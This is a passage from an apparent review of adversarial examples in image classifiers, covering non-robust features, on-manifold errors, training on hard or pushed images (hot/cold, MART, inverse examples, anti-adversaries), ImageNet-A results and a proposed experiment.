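The geometric argument explains how errors can be close to every image, but not why networks' decision boundaries lie where they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute crafted examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. These patterns make no sense to people, but they are present in the data, and a network that uses them classifies more test images correctly. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a pattern $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is clearly above zero, and non-robust if this no longer holds when an attacker can perturb each $x$ slightly.

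Their key experiment goes as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class for it by a fixed rule. Every dog becomes a cat, for example, and every cat becomes a bird.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinarily trained network give the image that wrong class.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong class as its label. To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
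4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

A network that learned the visible shapes would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reports that the new network scored 44% on CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations linked the training images to the right answers. So a perturbation that turns a dog into a "cat" contains something that also occurs in unaltered pictures of cats.

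The main published objection is that the second network merely copies the first. The first network determines both the perturbations and the labels they match, so the second can pick up what the first had learned. Training on another network's ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect without any crafted perturbation. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the experiment transfers features between networks, but say that this is their point, because the second network would have learned nothing useful if the perturbations didn't use patterns that work on new images.

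The reply includes an example with no perturbation. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes will also learn to associate green with frogs, and it will correctly label some real frogs. The horse image is a natural adversarial example, and its background is a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe.

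This supports the idea that natural and crafted errors share a cause, but the cause is very general. In both cases, the network relies on a cue that predicts a class without defining it, and it errs when the cue for the wrong class is present. The cue is a visible background in the horse example and an invisible pattern in a crafted image. Stopping a network from using one kind of cue would not necessarily stop it from using the other.

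Another comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, shows why the fixed rule in the first step matters. If the wrong classes are random, the visible content of the training images predicts nothing, and a perturbation can carry a faint trace of an ordinary, robust feature that is enough for the new network to learn from. With a fixed rule, the robust features strongly predict the wrong answers, so a faint trace can't outweigh them. The 44% result used a fixed rule and so doesn't have this weakness. But it shows only that brittle patterns are sufficient for moderate accuracy, not how much an ordinary network relies on them when shapes and colours are also informative.

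### Errors on realistic images

Crafted perturbations usually produce images that no camera would record. The data manifold is the set of images that the data source could produce, including unmodified photographs. If almost all the crafted images that cause errors lie off this manifold, they are weak evidence about errors on unmodified photographs.

Nobody can say exactly which photographs are on the manifold, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used drawings instead. A program turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a curve and draws it in a 60-by-60-pixel picture. The network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program can compute the right answer for any code, and by changing the code it can estimate how far a curve is from the point where the right answer changes.

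A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet has, classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. Its mistakes were mostly hard cases. Of the misclassified curves, 53% were within the smallest distance measured from the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all curves.

They then attacked the network in two ways. Pixel changes that were very hard to see reduced accuracy to 12.86%, often causing errors on curves with an obvious crossing. Changing the code instead, so that every altered picture was still a genuine drawing, reduced accuracy to 94.8% at the most damaging of nine strengths. They recomputed the right answer after each change to the code because the curve itself had moved. Keeping the perturbations on the manifold removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors, and those that remained tended to be on curves that people also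 find ambiguous.

Adding slightly noisy drawings to the training data had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%. Kindermans and Staats doubt that this would work as well on photographs, because the noise has to cover a volume that grows very quickly with the number of pixels. Doubling the width and height of the drawings already made the defence somewhat weaker. They expect that a network trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

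With enough clean data, the network made few blatant mistakes on unmodified drawings, so it had hardly any natural adversarial examples, but a tiny change to the pixels still caused an error almost every time. This is evidence against a shared cause for the two kinds of error. On the spheres, the search also stayed on the manifold and found errors near most points. Every error there is blatant, because the spheres have a gap between the classes and no ambiguous cases.

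Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, came to a more worrying conclusion. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects from 11 categories, choosing the camera and light positions at random from fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain material and the same background, so neither texture nor background could mislead the networks.

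The search started from a correctly classified image and moved the camera or the lights slightly, always within the ranges used for training, to find a misclassified view. It tried many small random changes and used the most damaging ones to choose the next round, without using gradients. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the search found an error, and the average size of the change as a percentage of the possible range.

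| Network | Accuracy on random views | Errors found by moving the camera | Size of camera change | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased convolutional network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

These cases are closer to natural adversarial examples than pixel attacks are, since each is an ordinary picture that could have appeared in training. But the networks were not good classifiers. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of randomly chosen views, and the researchers found no clear pattern in which camera positions or lighting caused the errors. When errors are this common and widespread, a search will often find one nearby. The most accurate of the three networks was also the hardest to fool by moving the camera.

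Madan and colleagues think the errors occur because most images in high-dimensional data lie close to a true boundary between classes, and a network can only approximate that boundary. Their evidence comes from a much simpler problem, separating two boxes of random points, where the errors cluster along the edge of a class. In that problem, going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. The explanation is harder to apply to the rendered objects, because a chair is still a chair however far the camera moves, so no camera movement crosses a true boundary.

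The researchers also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. The search found views that fooled ResNet-18 and CLIP, but the researchers say they can't be sure these generated views belong to the same distribution as the originals.

### Exponential misalignment

The most recent version of the geometric account concerns the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold for "cat", for example, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9.

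Their main estimate of the set's dimension is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

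For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so the paper concludes that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

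The paper makes this precise with a toy model in which the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about $(D-d)/6$, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With $D = 3{,}072$, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for a region with all 3,072.

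It follows that networks that resist attacks better should have regions of lower dimension, and that those regions should be further from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while the samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

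The method would probably confirm the first prediction even if dimension had no effect on robustness. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny step is enough to reach 90% confidence and leaves the sample almost unchanged. The samples' participation ratio will then be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. In the paper's measurements, samples from the least robust networks did stay very close to their starting points. The estimate therefore partly measures how easily a network can be fooled, so its correlation with robustness is weak evidence that dimension is the cause.

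"Dimension" is also a loose term here. If a network's probabilities vary smoothly, any small enough change to an image in the region keeps the probability above 0.9, so the region always has all 3,072 dimensions. The estimates describe how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. This spread does differ between networks, and the recognisable horses suggest that it is related to human perception in some way.

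### Which photographs a network gets wrong

These accounts explain well why a tiny change can correct so many mistakes, but not why a network misclassifies one clear photograph and not another. The limit for the spheres depends only on the number of errors, so it doesn't determine which inputs are misclassified. The exponential misalignment account implies that every photograph, including the great majority that networks classify correctly, is close to the region of every wrong class.

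DenseNet-121 also misclassified almost all of the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Geometry alone doesn't predict that different networks will fail on the same photographs.

The errors on ImageNet-A are also more stable than would be expected if the images had only just crossed a boundary. If the boundary were flat and a photograph lay 0.05 on the wrong side, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would return about 31% of its noisy copies to the right side. Yet the networks that filtered ImageNet-A misclassified all ten crops of every photograph in it. Cropping changes pixel values far more than noise does, though not at random. For a typical image near a boundary, the networks would probably have classified at least one of the ten crops correctly. A carefully computed change might still correct these errors.

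Non-robust features offer a better explanation for the shared failures. Networks trained on the same pictures can learn the same brittle patterns, and all of them would misclassify a photograph that contains the patterns of a wrong class. However, Ilyas and colleagues tested crafted images and did not show that the photographs in ImageNet-A contain such patterns. If the photographs do, networks that have learned not to rely on brittle patterns should classify many of them correctly.

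## The proposal to train on hard or extreme positives

When networks misclassify a clear photograph of an alligator, an obvious response is to train them on more pictures like it, labelled "alligator". Such a picture is a hard positive, an example that belongs to a class but the network does not confidently assign to it. Researchers can collect hard positives or make them by altering easier images. A more ambitious idea is to train on "extreme positives", examples that keep their label but lie at an extreme of the class.

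"Extreme positive" is not a standard term in research on adversarial training. It could mean an image pushed across the decision boundary, so that the network misclassifies it although people can still see what it shows, or an image pushed deeper into its own class, so that the network becomes more confident of the right answer.

Hard and extreme positives have very different effects on training. Suppose a network gives a photograph of an alligator a 60% probability of being one, for a cross-entropy loss of about 0.5. Pushing the photograph across the decision boundary might lower the probability to 2% and raise the loss to 3.9. Pushing it deeper into the class might raise the probability to 95% and lower the loss to 0.05. Both images keep the label "alligator", but training on the first will usually change the network's parameters a lot, while training on the second will hardly change them.

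### Hard positives and the hot/cold method

In the paper that introduced the PASS similarity score, Rozsa and colleagues argued for training on images further past the boundary than those used before. Earlier researchers had trained on the smallest changes that caused an error. The resulting images lie only just past the boundary, so a network can learn them by moving it slightly. Rozsa and colleagues thought that networks fit their boundaries too tightly around the training images, and that examples further out, in many different directions, would correct this better. They made a hard positive by multiplying an adversarial perturbation by a constant of at least 1 and required the result to stay above a minimum PASS score.

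Random changes are an inefficient way to find such examples. Rozsa and colleagues used a program called InfiMNIST to make a million slightly distorted and noisy digits, and their networks misclassified only about 2.2% of them. The fast gradient sign method finds errors far more often, but it gives only one direction per image. Their own "hot/cold" method gives one direction for every wrong class:

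1. Feed the image $x$ to the network and record the score $h_j(x)$ of each class $j$, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Choose a wrong class $\tilde{y}$ to move towards (the "hot" class). The current class $y$ is the "cold" one.
3. Make a list with one number per class. Enter $|h_{\tilde{y}}(x)|$ for the hot class, $-h_y(x)$ for the cold class and zero for the rest.
4. Pass this list backwards through the network to the pixels, as in an ordinary gradient calculation.
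5. Search in the resulting direction for the smallest change that flips the answer, as in the fast flipping attribute method.
6. To make a hard positive, go further in the same direction, for example by 5%. Then round the pixel values and check the PASS score.

With the list held fixed, step 4 gives the direction

$$\eta = |h_{\tilde{y}}(x)|\,\frac{\partial h_{\tilde{y}}}{\partial x} - h_y(x)\,\frac{\partial h_y}{\partial x}.$$

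If a handwritten 9 has a score of 12 for "9" and 6 for "4", the method raises the score for "4" with a weight of 6 and lowers the score for "9" with a weight of 12. Choosing "2" instead of "4" as the hot class gives a different direction. The changes often look like pieces of strokes rather than speckle, and Rozsa and colleagues think such changes are more likely to occur naturally.

### Fine-tuning LeNet and GoogLeNet

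The main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Rozsa and colleagues trained three copies on MNIST for 10,000 steps. For each kind of alteration, they then fine-tuned each copy (continued its training) in three separate runs of 20,000 steps, with the altered digits in a different random order each time, which gave nine networks.

They tested the networks on the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits and on 70,000 crafted digits held out of training. The crafted digits came from all three original networks and were of 14 types. The table gives average error rates in percent.

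| Altered digits used in training | Error on ordinary digits | Error on crafted digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 64.21 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790 | 31.06 |
| Raw gradient | 0.697 | 29.61 |
| Random distortions (InfiMNIST) | 0.697 | 48.35 |
| Hot/cold, smallest change | 0.683 | 21.10 |
| Hot/cold, 5% past the smallest change | 0.673 | 14.85 |

The first column covers ordinary, unmodified digits, so it shows some progress on natural errors. Mistakes fell from about 94 to about 67 in 10,000. But the random distortions did nearly as well, with about 70 mistakes, and Rozsa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between them and the hot/cold method is not statistically significant. Going 5% past the smallest change corrected only one more digit on average than stopping there. Some of the improvement may also come from extra training, since the unaltered LeNet seems to have had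 only the first 10,000 steps.

The hot/cold networks trained on about 340,000 altered digits and the InfiMNIST networks on a million, while the raw gradient method matched InfiMNIST with only 37,663. Crafted digits are therefore more useful per image than random distortions, but this advantage may not matter when random distortions are very easy to make.

The results on crafted digits are better evidence for larger pushes, because the extra 5% reduced the error rate by more than six points. But the test favours the hot/cold method, which produced 12 of the 14 types of crafted digit, two of them with amplified changes. Networks trained only on the altered digits with the highest PASS scores did worse on both tests than networks trained on those with intermediate scores. Digits with the lowest scores were also less useful, so an intermediate distance seems to work best.

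Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned GoogLeNet on photographs. They took 15 correctly classified ImageNet images from each of the 1,000 classes, altered each one towards 20 wrong classes, and kept the roughly 250,000 results with a PASS score above 0.99. They mixed these with the 1.28 million original training images and trained for about 25 more epochs. The fine-tuned network misclassified 30.55% of the unmodified validation images.

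It's hard to tell how large the improvement was. The paper gives the reduction in error as 0.000207% per added image, which for 250,000 images would be about 52 percentage points. The original network would then have had an error rate above 80%, far too high for GoogLeNet, so the figure must be a misprint or use a different unit. The paper also didn't compare the result with that of a network trained for 25 more epochs on the original images alone. And a PASS limit of 0.99 allows only very small changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of pushing photographs far past the boundary.

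Neither experiment singled out the unmodified images that the original network had misclassified. In the facial-attribute study, Rozsa and colleagues came closer by suggesting, as future work, fine-tuning networks on natural adversarial examples after a small change that corrects the network's error, or after a change slightly too small to correct it. The second kind of image would probably be more useful, because the network still misclassifies it and so has more to learn from it.

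### Misclassification-aware adversarial training

Adversarial training usually treats all training images alike, including those the network already misclassifies. Attacking those images makes a wrong answer more wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* whether misclassified images need separate treatment.

They adversarially trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the unmodified training images correctly. They set aside the 13% it got wrong, about 6,500 images, and an equally large group it got right. Then they trained several new networks of the same design, treating one group differently each time, and attacked the test images.

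- When they left the misclassified group unperturbed during training, robust accuracy fell drastically. Leaving the other group unperturbed made little difference.
- When they attacked the misclassified group with a weak one-step method instead of a ten-step one, robust accuracy barely changed. Doing the same to the other group lowered it.
- When they added a penalty for giving different answers to an image and its perturbed version, robust accuracy rose, and it rose more if the penalty applied to the misclassified group.

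The second result counts against pushing such images to extremes. The misclassified images had to be perturbed for the network to become robust, but weak perturbations worked about as well as strong ones.

Wang and colleagues turned the third result into misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). Its loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ and perturbed version $\hat{x}$ is

$$\ell = \text{BCE}\big(p(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

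Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class. The first term, boosted cross-entropy, is

$$\text{BCE}\big(p(\hat{x}), y\big) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big).$$

It penalises a low probability for the correct class and, separately, a high probability for the most probable wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The last factor makes the KL penalty larger for images that are hard for the network. With $\lambda = 6$, the value in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the penalty has a weight of 0.6 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 4.8 if that probability is 0.2.

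The KL penalty conflicts with the first term when the network misclassifies the unmodified image. If the network labels an unmodified cat "dog", the first term pushes the prediction for the perturbed image towards "cat", while the penalty pushes it towards the prediction for the unmodified image, which favours "dog". *A3T* (2022) describes MART as filling the space around a misclassified image with samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. *A3T* instead proposes training on perturbed versions with a lower loss, so that misclassified images distort the decision boundary less.

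### Inverse adversarial examples

In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) address the same conflict by altering the original image so that the network becomes more confident in the correct class. They call the result an inverse adversarial example, and train the network to match its output for the perturbed image to its output for this example rather than the original.

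The calculation is projected gradient descent in the opposite direction, with steps that lower the loss. Pixel values may change by up to 4 grey levels, half the range allowed to the attack. The loss for an inverse example $\check{x}$ is

$$L_{\text{Inv}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\check{x}), y\big) + \beta\Big[\|F(\check{x}) - F(x)\|_1 - \|F(\check{x}) - F(\hat{x})\|_1\Big].$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ gives the class probabilities, and $F$ gives the internal features that feed the network's last layer. The term in brackets keeps the features of the inverse example close to those of the original image and away from those of the attacked one. The training loss is then

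$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\bar{p}\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the network's answer to the inverse example, averaged over epochs once training has settled down. The network never trains directly on the extreme positive with its label. It trains on the attacked image, and the extreme positive only supplies a target for it.

Dong and colleagues also save computation by using a single inverse perturbation for each class. They add it to every image of that class and update it during training. The table compares this version with other methods on the same network design, ResNet-18. TRADES penalises differences between predictions on original and attacked images without giving more weight to hard images, and HAT is an earlier method for improving the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack,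 a combination of four attacks, with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.80 | 47.68 | 57.39 | 23.18 |
| TRADES | 82.45 | 48.88 | 54.36 | 23.14 |
| MART | 82.20 | 48.04 | 54.78 | 24.58 |
| HAT | 84.86 | 48.85 | 58.73 | 23.34 |
| Inverse examples, one per class | 85.01 | 49.11 | 59.55 | 25.73 |

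Inverse examples give the best score in every column, but the lead over HAT on CIFAR-10 is only 0.15 points in clean accuracy and 0.26 in robust accuracy. The paper's tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The lead is larger on CIFAR-100. MART beats ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points against projected gradient descent but by only 0.4 against AutoAttack.

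The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. In the paper's comparison, clean accuracy rose above 85% only when all images of a class shared an inverse perturbation. A shared perturbation can't be tailored to the error on a particular image, so it may help mainly by giving the network a steadier target. If the main benefit came from correcting misclassified images, a separate perturbation for each image should also work well, but that version reached a clean accuracy of 83.97%, almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, and a robust accuracy of 48.33%.

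Dong and colleagues ranked the test images by loss and compared accuracy on the easier and harder halves under attack. At an attack strength of 8 grey levels, the gap between the halves was 73.6 points with TRADES and 69.4 with inverse examples. The method therefore helps the harder half a little, but most of the gap remains. The clean scores include unmodified images that networks misclassify, but the paper does not report how many errors the method corrected or how many new ones it introduced.

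### Anti-adversaries

Zhou, Yang and Wu, in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, do train directly on images pushed deeper into their class. Their "anti-adversary" is the image, within a small distance of the original, that gives the lowest loss:

$$x_{\text{anti}} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big).$$

They argue against attacking some training images, particularly those with wrong labels. If a picture of a truck is labelled "cat", an attack increases the network's already large loss on it, and the network then has to distort its decision boundary further to fit the mistake. An anti-adversarial change makes the network more likely to classify the picture as a cat, so the loss falls and the picture has less influence on training.

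Leaving out some constraints that keep the error rates of the classes similar, the loss for each image is

$$\alpha_x\Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)\Big] + \beta_x\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{anti}}), y\big), \qquad \alpha_x + \beta_x = 1.$$

The first part trains on the original image and its attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$, and the second part trains on the anti-adversary. A separate small network sets the weights $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$ from six measurements, including the image's loss and the size of its class. Zhou and colleagues train this small network on 300 images per class with clean labels.

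They also give a theoretical argument, which a simplified case illustrates. Suppose two classes of equal size and spread lie on a line, centred at −2 and 2, so the best boundary is at 0. Attacks that move both classes 0.2 towards each other leave the boundary at 0. Moving the left class 0.2 away from the boundary, to −2.2, and the right class 0.2 towards it, to 1.8, shifts the best boundary to −0.2. Attacks on the right class alone would have to be twice as large to produce the same shift. Combining the two directions therefore gives more control over the boundary, but the shift reduces errors in one class and increases them in the other. Their theorems, which cover classes of unequal spread or size, show the same trade-off but don't prove that total errors must fall.

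Anti-adversaries lowered both error rates in the experiments. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the networks misclassified 15.5% of unmodified test images and 56.4% of attacked ones. With anti-adversaries, they misclassified 14.6% and 28.6%. When the researchers gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the error rates were 15.6% and 52.8% with ordinary adversarial training and 14.6% and 28.5% with anti-adversaries. As intended, the method pushed most of the mislabelled images deeper into the class they were labelled as.

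The robust results look too good. An error rate of 28.6% means a robust accuracy of about 71%, while Dong and colleagues report 54.6% for a similar network against projected gradient descent of the same strength. Even their most robust network, which was larger and trained on a million extra synthetic images, reached only 61.4% against AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues used ten-step attacks in their main tests. Li and colleagues note that many earlier defences seemed to work only because they hid the gradients that attackers follow, and better attacks defeated them. Anti-adversarial training could also hide gradients, and testing it with AutoAttack would help to show whether it does.

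The gain of about one percentage point on unmodified images doesn't have this problem. But it is also an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the networks improved on the photographs they had found hardest.

The method may also be unsuitable for natural adversarial examples. A hard photograph with the right label has a high loss, just like an easy photograph with the wrong label. Pushing the hard photograph deeper into its class reduces what the network learns from it, when the aim is to learn more. If tiny crafted changes carry brittle patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues found, training on photographs of alligators with added "alligator" patterns could also make a network rely more on those patterns, unless adversarial training on the other images prevents it.

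### Overfitting to the hardest images

Pushing images the other way, across the boundary, can cause overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often rises at first and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on its training images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced this decline to the hardest training images.

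They measured an image's difficulty by its average loss over the whole of training, ranked against the other images. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images from CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from each class. Under ordinary adversarial training with changes of up to 8 grey levels:

- the network trained on the easiest images did not decline;
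- the network trained on random images did;
- the network trained on the hardest images hardly did better than guessing on attacked test images, and longer training and other optimisation methods didn't help.

The timing was similar when they trained on the whole set. The network fitted the easy images first. Its loss on the hard ones fell mainly in the later epochs, while robust error on the test set rose.

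Without perturbations, the network trained on the hardest images did much better, and the difference between easy and hard training images was far smaller. A theorem for a simple linear classifier explains why the size of the perturbation matters. On one group of test points, the error rate under attack has the form $P(Z > m - \epsilon)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack and $m$ is a margin that is larger if the training examples were easier. For illustration, if $m$ were 2 after training on easy examples and 1.5 after training on hard ones, the error rates without an attack would be 2.3% and 6.7%. An attack of size 1 would raise them to 15.9% and 30.9%, widening the gap from about 4 points to 15.

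These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that robustness depends heavily on the misclassified training images. But Wang and colleagues kept the other 87% of the training set and used a small network to select the misclassified images. Liu and colleagues also found that leaving out the hardest images is not the best policy, because adding harder images still improved the results if training stopped before the decline. Hard images seem to be useful in moderation, alongside easier ones.

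Several methods already vary how hard the network is trained on each image. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one that looks for "friendly" attacks, which help accuracy, and another that weights each image by an estimate of its position. Liu and colleagues report that the methods that prevent the decline all avoid fitting the hardest attacked images, by adjusting either the images or their labels. They also report that one method that concentrates on hard images was not robust against attacks designed for it.

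This may also be why inverse examples help. Dong and colleagues found that their method largely prevents the decline, and they suggest it does so by regulating the images that have a large loss. If so, pushing images deeper into their class helps by making training on hard images gentler rather than by teaching the network to recognise them.

Liu's study gives more reason for caution about training on attacked images than on unmodified hard photographs. Its ordinary training runs are the closer comparison for adding real misclassified photographs to a training set, and the harm in those runs was modest. The study measured performance on the whole test set, not on natural adversarial examples.

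### When a pushed image stops deserving its label

Some of the hardest images in Liu's ranking were ambiguous or mislabeled before anyone altered them. Pushing an image further from its class makes this problem worse. If an altered 9 has become a 4, it is no longer a hard positive for "9", and training a network to call it a 9 teaches the network an error.

A similarity score such as PASS can't establish whether an altered image still belongs to its original class. Closing the small gap at the top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9 while changing very few pixels, so the PASS score may stay high. A photograph of a cat at dusk can score low against the same scene at noon, though it clearly shows a cat. Rozsa and colleagues designed PASS to measure whether the altered picture is still a plausible view of the original. They give the example of a face with distorted proportions, which a person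 might still recognise despite noticing that something was wrong. The change is noticeable, but the picture could still be a good hard positive.

The hot/cold method needs particular care because it deliberately adds features of the wrong class. Its stroke-like changes look more natural on digits than speckle does, but they are also the most likely to turn one digit into another. Rozsa and colleagues set their limits with PASS scores and did not report asking people to read the altered digits.

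The network's confidence can't be used to judge images pushed deeper into their class either, because it can reach its maximum for pictures with no recognisable content, as in *Amicable Aid*. Small pushes of 4 grey levels avoid that problem, but they can't correct a wrong label, such as "cat" for the picture of a truck.

An altered image should keep its label only if people who haven't seen the original or its label still name the same class. If they disagree, the label could divide the probability between the classes, or the image could be left out. The computer-drawn curves of Kindermans and Staats would make it easy to test how far one can usefully alter an image, because the program can recompute the label without asking anyone.

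### An experiment that would test the proposal

None of these studies trained networks on hard or extreme positives and then measured accuracy on a separate set of natural adversarial examples. They tested on perturbed images, or on whole test sets of mostly easy images. Improvement on perturbed images may not carry over to natural adversarial examples, which Li and colleagues point out are difficult to synthesise.

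A direct test would start with several copies of one trained network and continue training each copy on the original images plus one kind of addition:

1. nothing, with the same number of further training steps;
2. random crops, shifts, distortions and noise, including random noise of the same size as the crafted changes;
3. crafted images just past the decision boundary;
4. crafted images well past the boundary that people still recognise;
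5. images pushed deeper into their class;
6. new, unmodified photographs that the network gets wrong.

Every group except the first would get the same number of added images. All the groups should get the same number of training steps and the same effort in tuning, and the researchers should repeat each run with different random starts. Making crafted images takes extra computation, so in a second comparison the random-augmentation group should get the same total computing time and use it for more images. The MNIST results show why the second group matters.

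The test photographs should come from a fresh random sample, and people should name the objects without seeing a suggested label. The starting network's errors on this sample are natural adversarial examples in the broader sense. A search for small corrections, like that of Rozsa and colleagues, would show which of these errors also meet the narrower definition. Tao and colleagues could correct every error of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, so recording how large a correction each photograph needs would be better than recording only whether one exists.

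The researchers should finalize these sets before the extra training begins. Recounting natural adversarial examples in the narrower sense afterwards could be very misleading, because after adversarial training an error may stop qualifying when a tiny change no longer corrects it, even though the network still gets the photograph wrong.

Choosing photographs by the starting network's mistakes creates another problem, because almost any further training will correct some of those mistakes and cause new ones elsewhere, as it did in the facial-attribute study. The first group in the list measures this effect. Accuracy on the whole random sample would show the new mistakes, and a second test set, filtered as ImageNet-A was but with unrelated networks, would show whether the improvement extends beyond one network's errors.

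The results would help identify the cause of the errors. If crafted hard positives corrected only the photographs that needed tiny changes to be classified correctly, they would be repairing badly placed decision boundaries. If only new photographs helped with the rest, the network had probably lacked examples of those poses and settings, which altering pixels could not have supplied. If random augmentation worked as well as the crafted images, the benefit would come from the extra variety rather than the difficulty.

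## Does adversarial training reduce errors on unmodified images?

Whether adversarial training should help with natural adversarial examples depends on what causes the errors, which is disputed. It should correct many of them if the cause is brittle patterns, but there is little reason to expect an improvement if misleading backgrounds or unfamiliar poses are responsible.

### ImageNet-A scores for adversarial training and augmentation

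Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained. It correctly classified 126 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A (1.68%), compared with 163 (2.17%) for an ordinary ResNet-50. They report the score without stating how strong the attack used in training was.

They also tried six kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images in ways that aren't chosen to fool the network. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s.

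| Training method | What it does to the training images | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adds crafted perturbations | 1.68 |
| Ordinary training | – | 2.17 |
| Style transfer | Repaints them with textures from artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix | Blends several altered versions of an image | 3.8 |
| Cutout | Covers random regions | 4.4 |
| MoEx | Swaps statistics of internal features between images | 5.5 |
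| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 6.6 |
| CutMix | Pastes a region of one image into another | 7.3 |

Even with CutMix, the network misclassified 92.7% of the photographs. The more successful methods hide part of a picture or combine two pictures. This may help by preparing a network for objects that are partly covered or surrounded by clutter, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

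Training on the hard photographs worked no better. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs with their correct labels. Its accuracy on the other 20% was below 2%. This is discouraging for training on hard positives, but it isn't a fair test, because the set has only about 30 training photographs per class and its builders removed most repetitions of the same confusion. A network therefore has few chances to learn from one mistake how to avoid another.

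### What the low score implies about brittle patterns

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ordinary ResNet-50s misclassified, so a network that makes different mistakes should do well on it. The score of 1.68% therefore suggests that the adversarially trained network makes many of the same mistakes.

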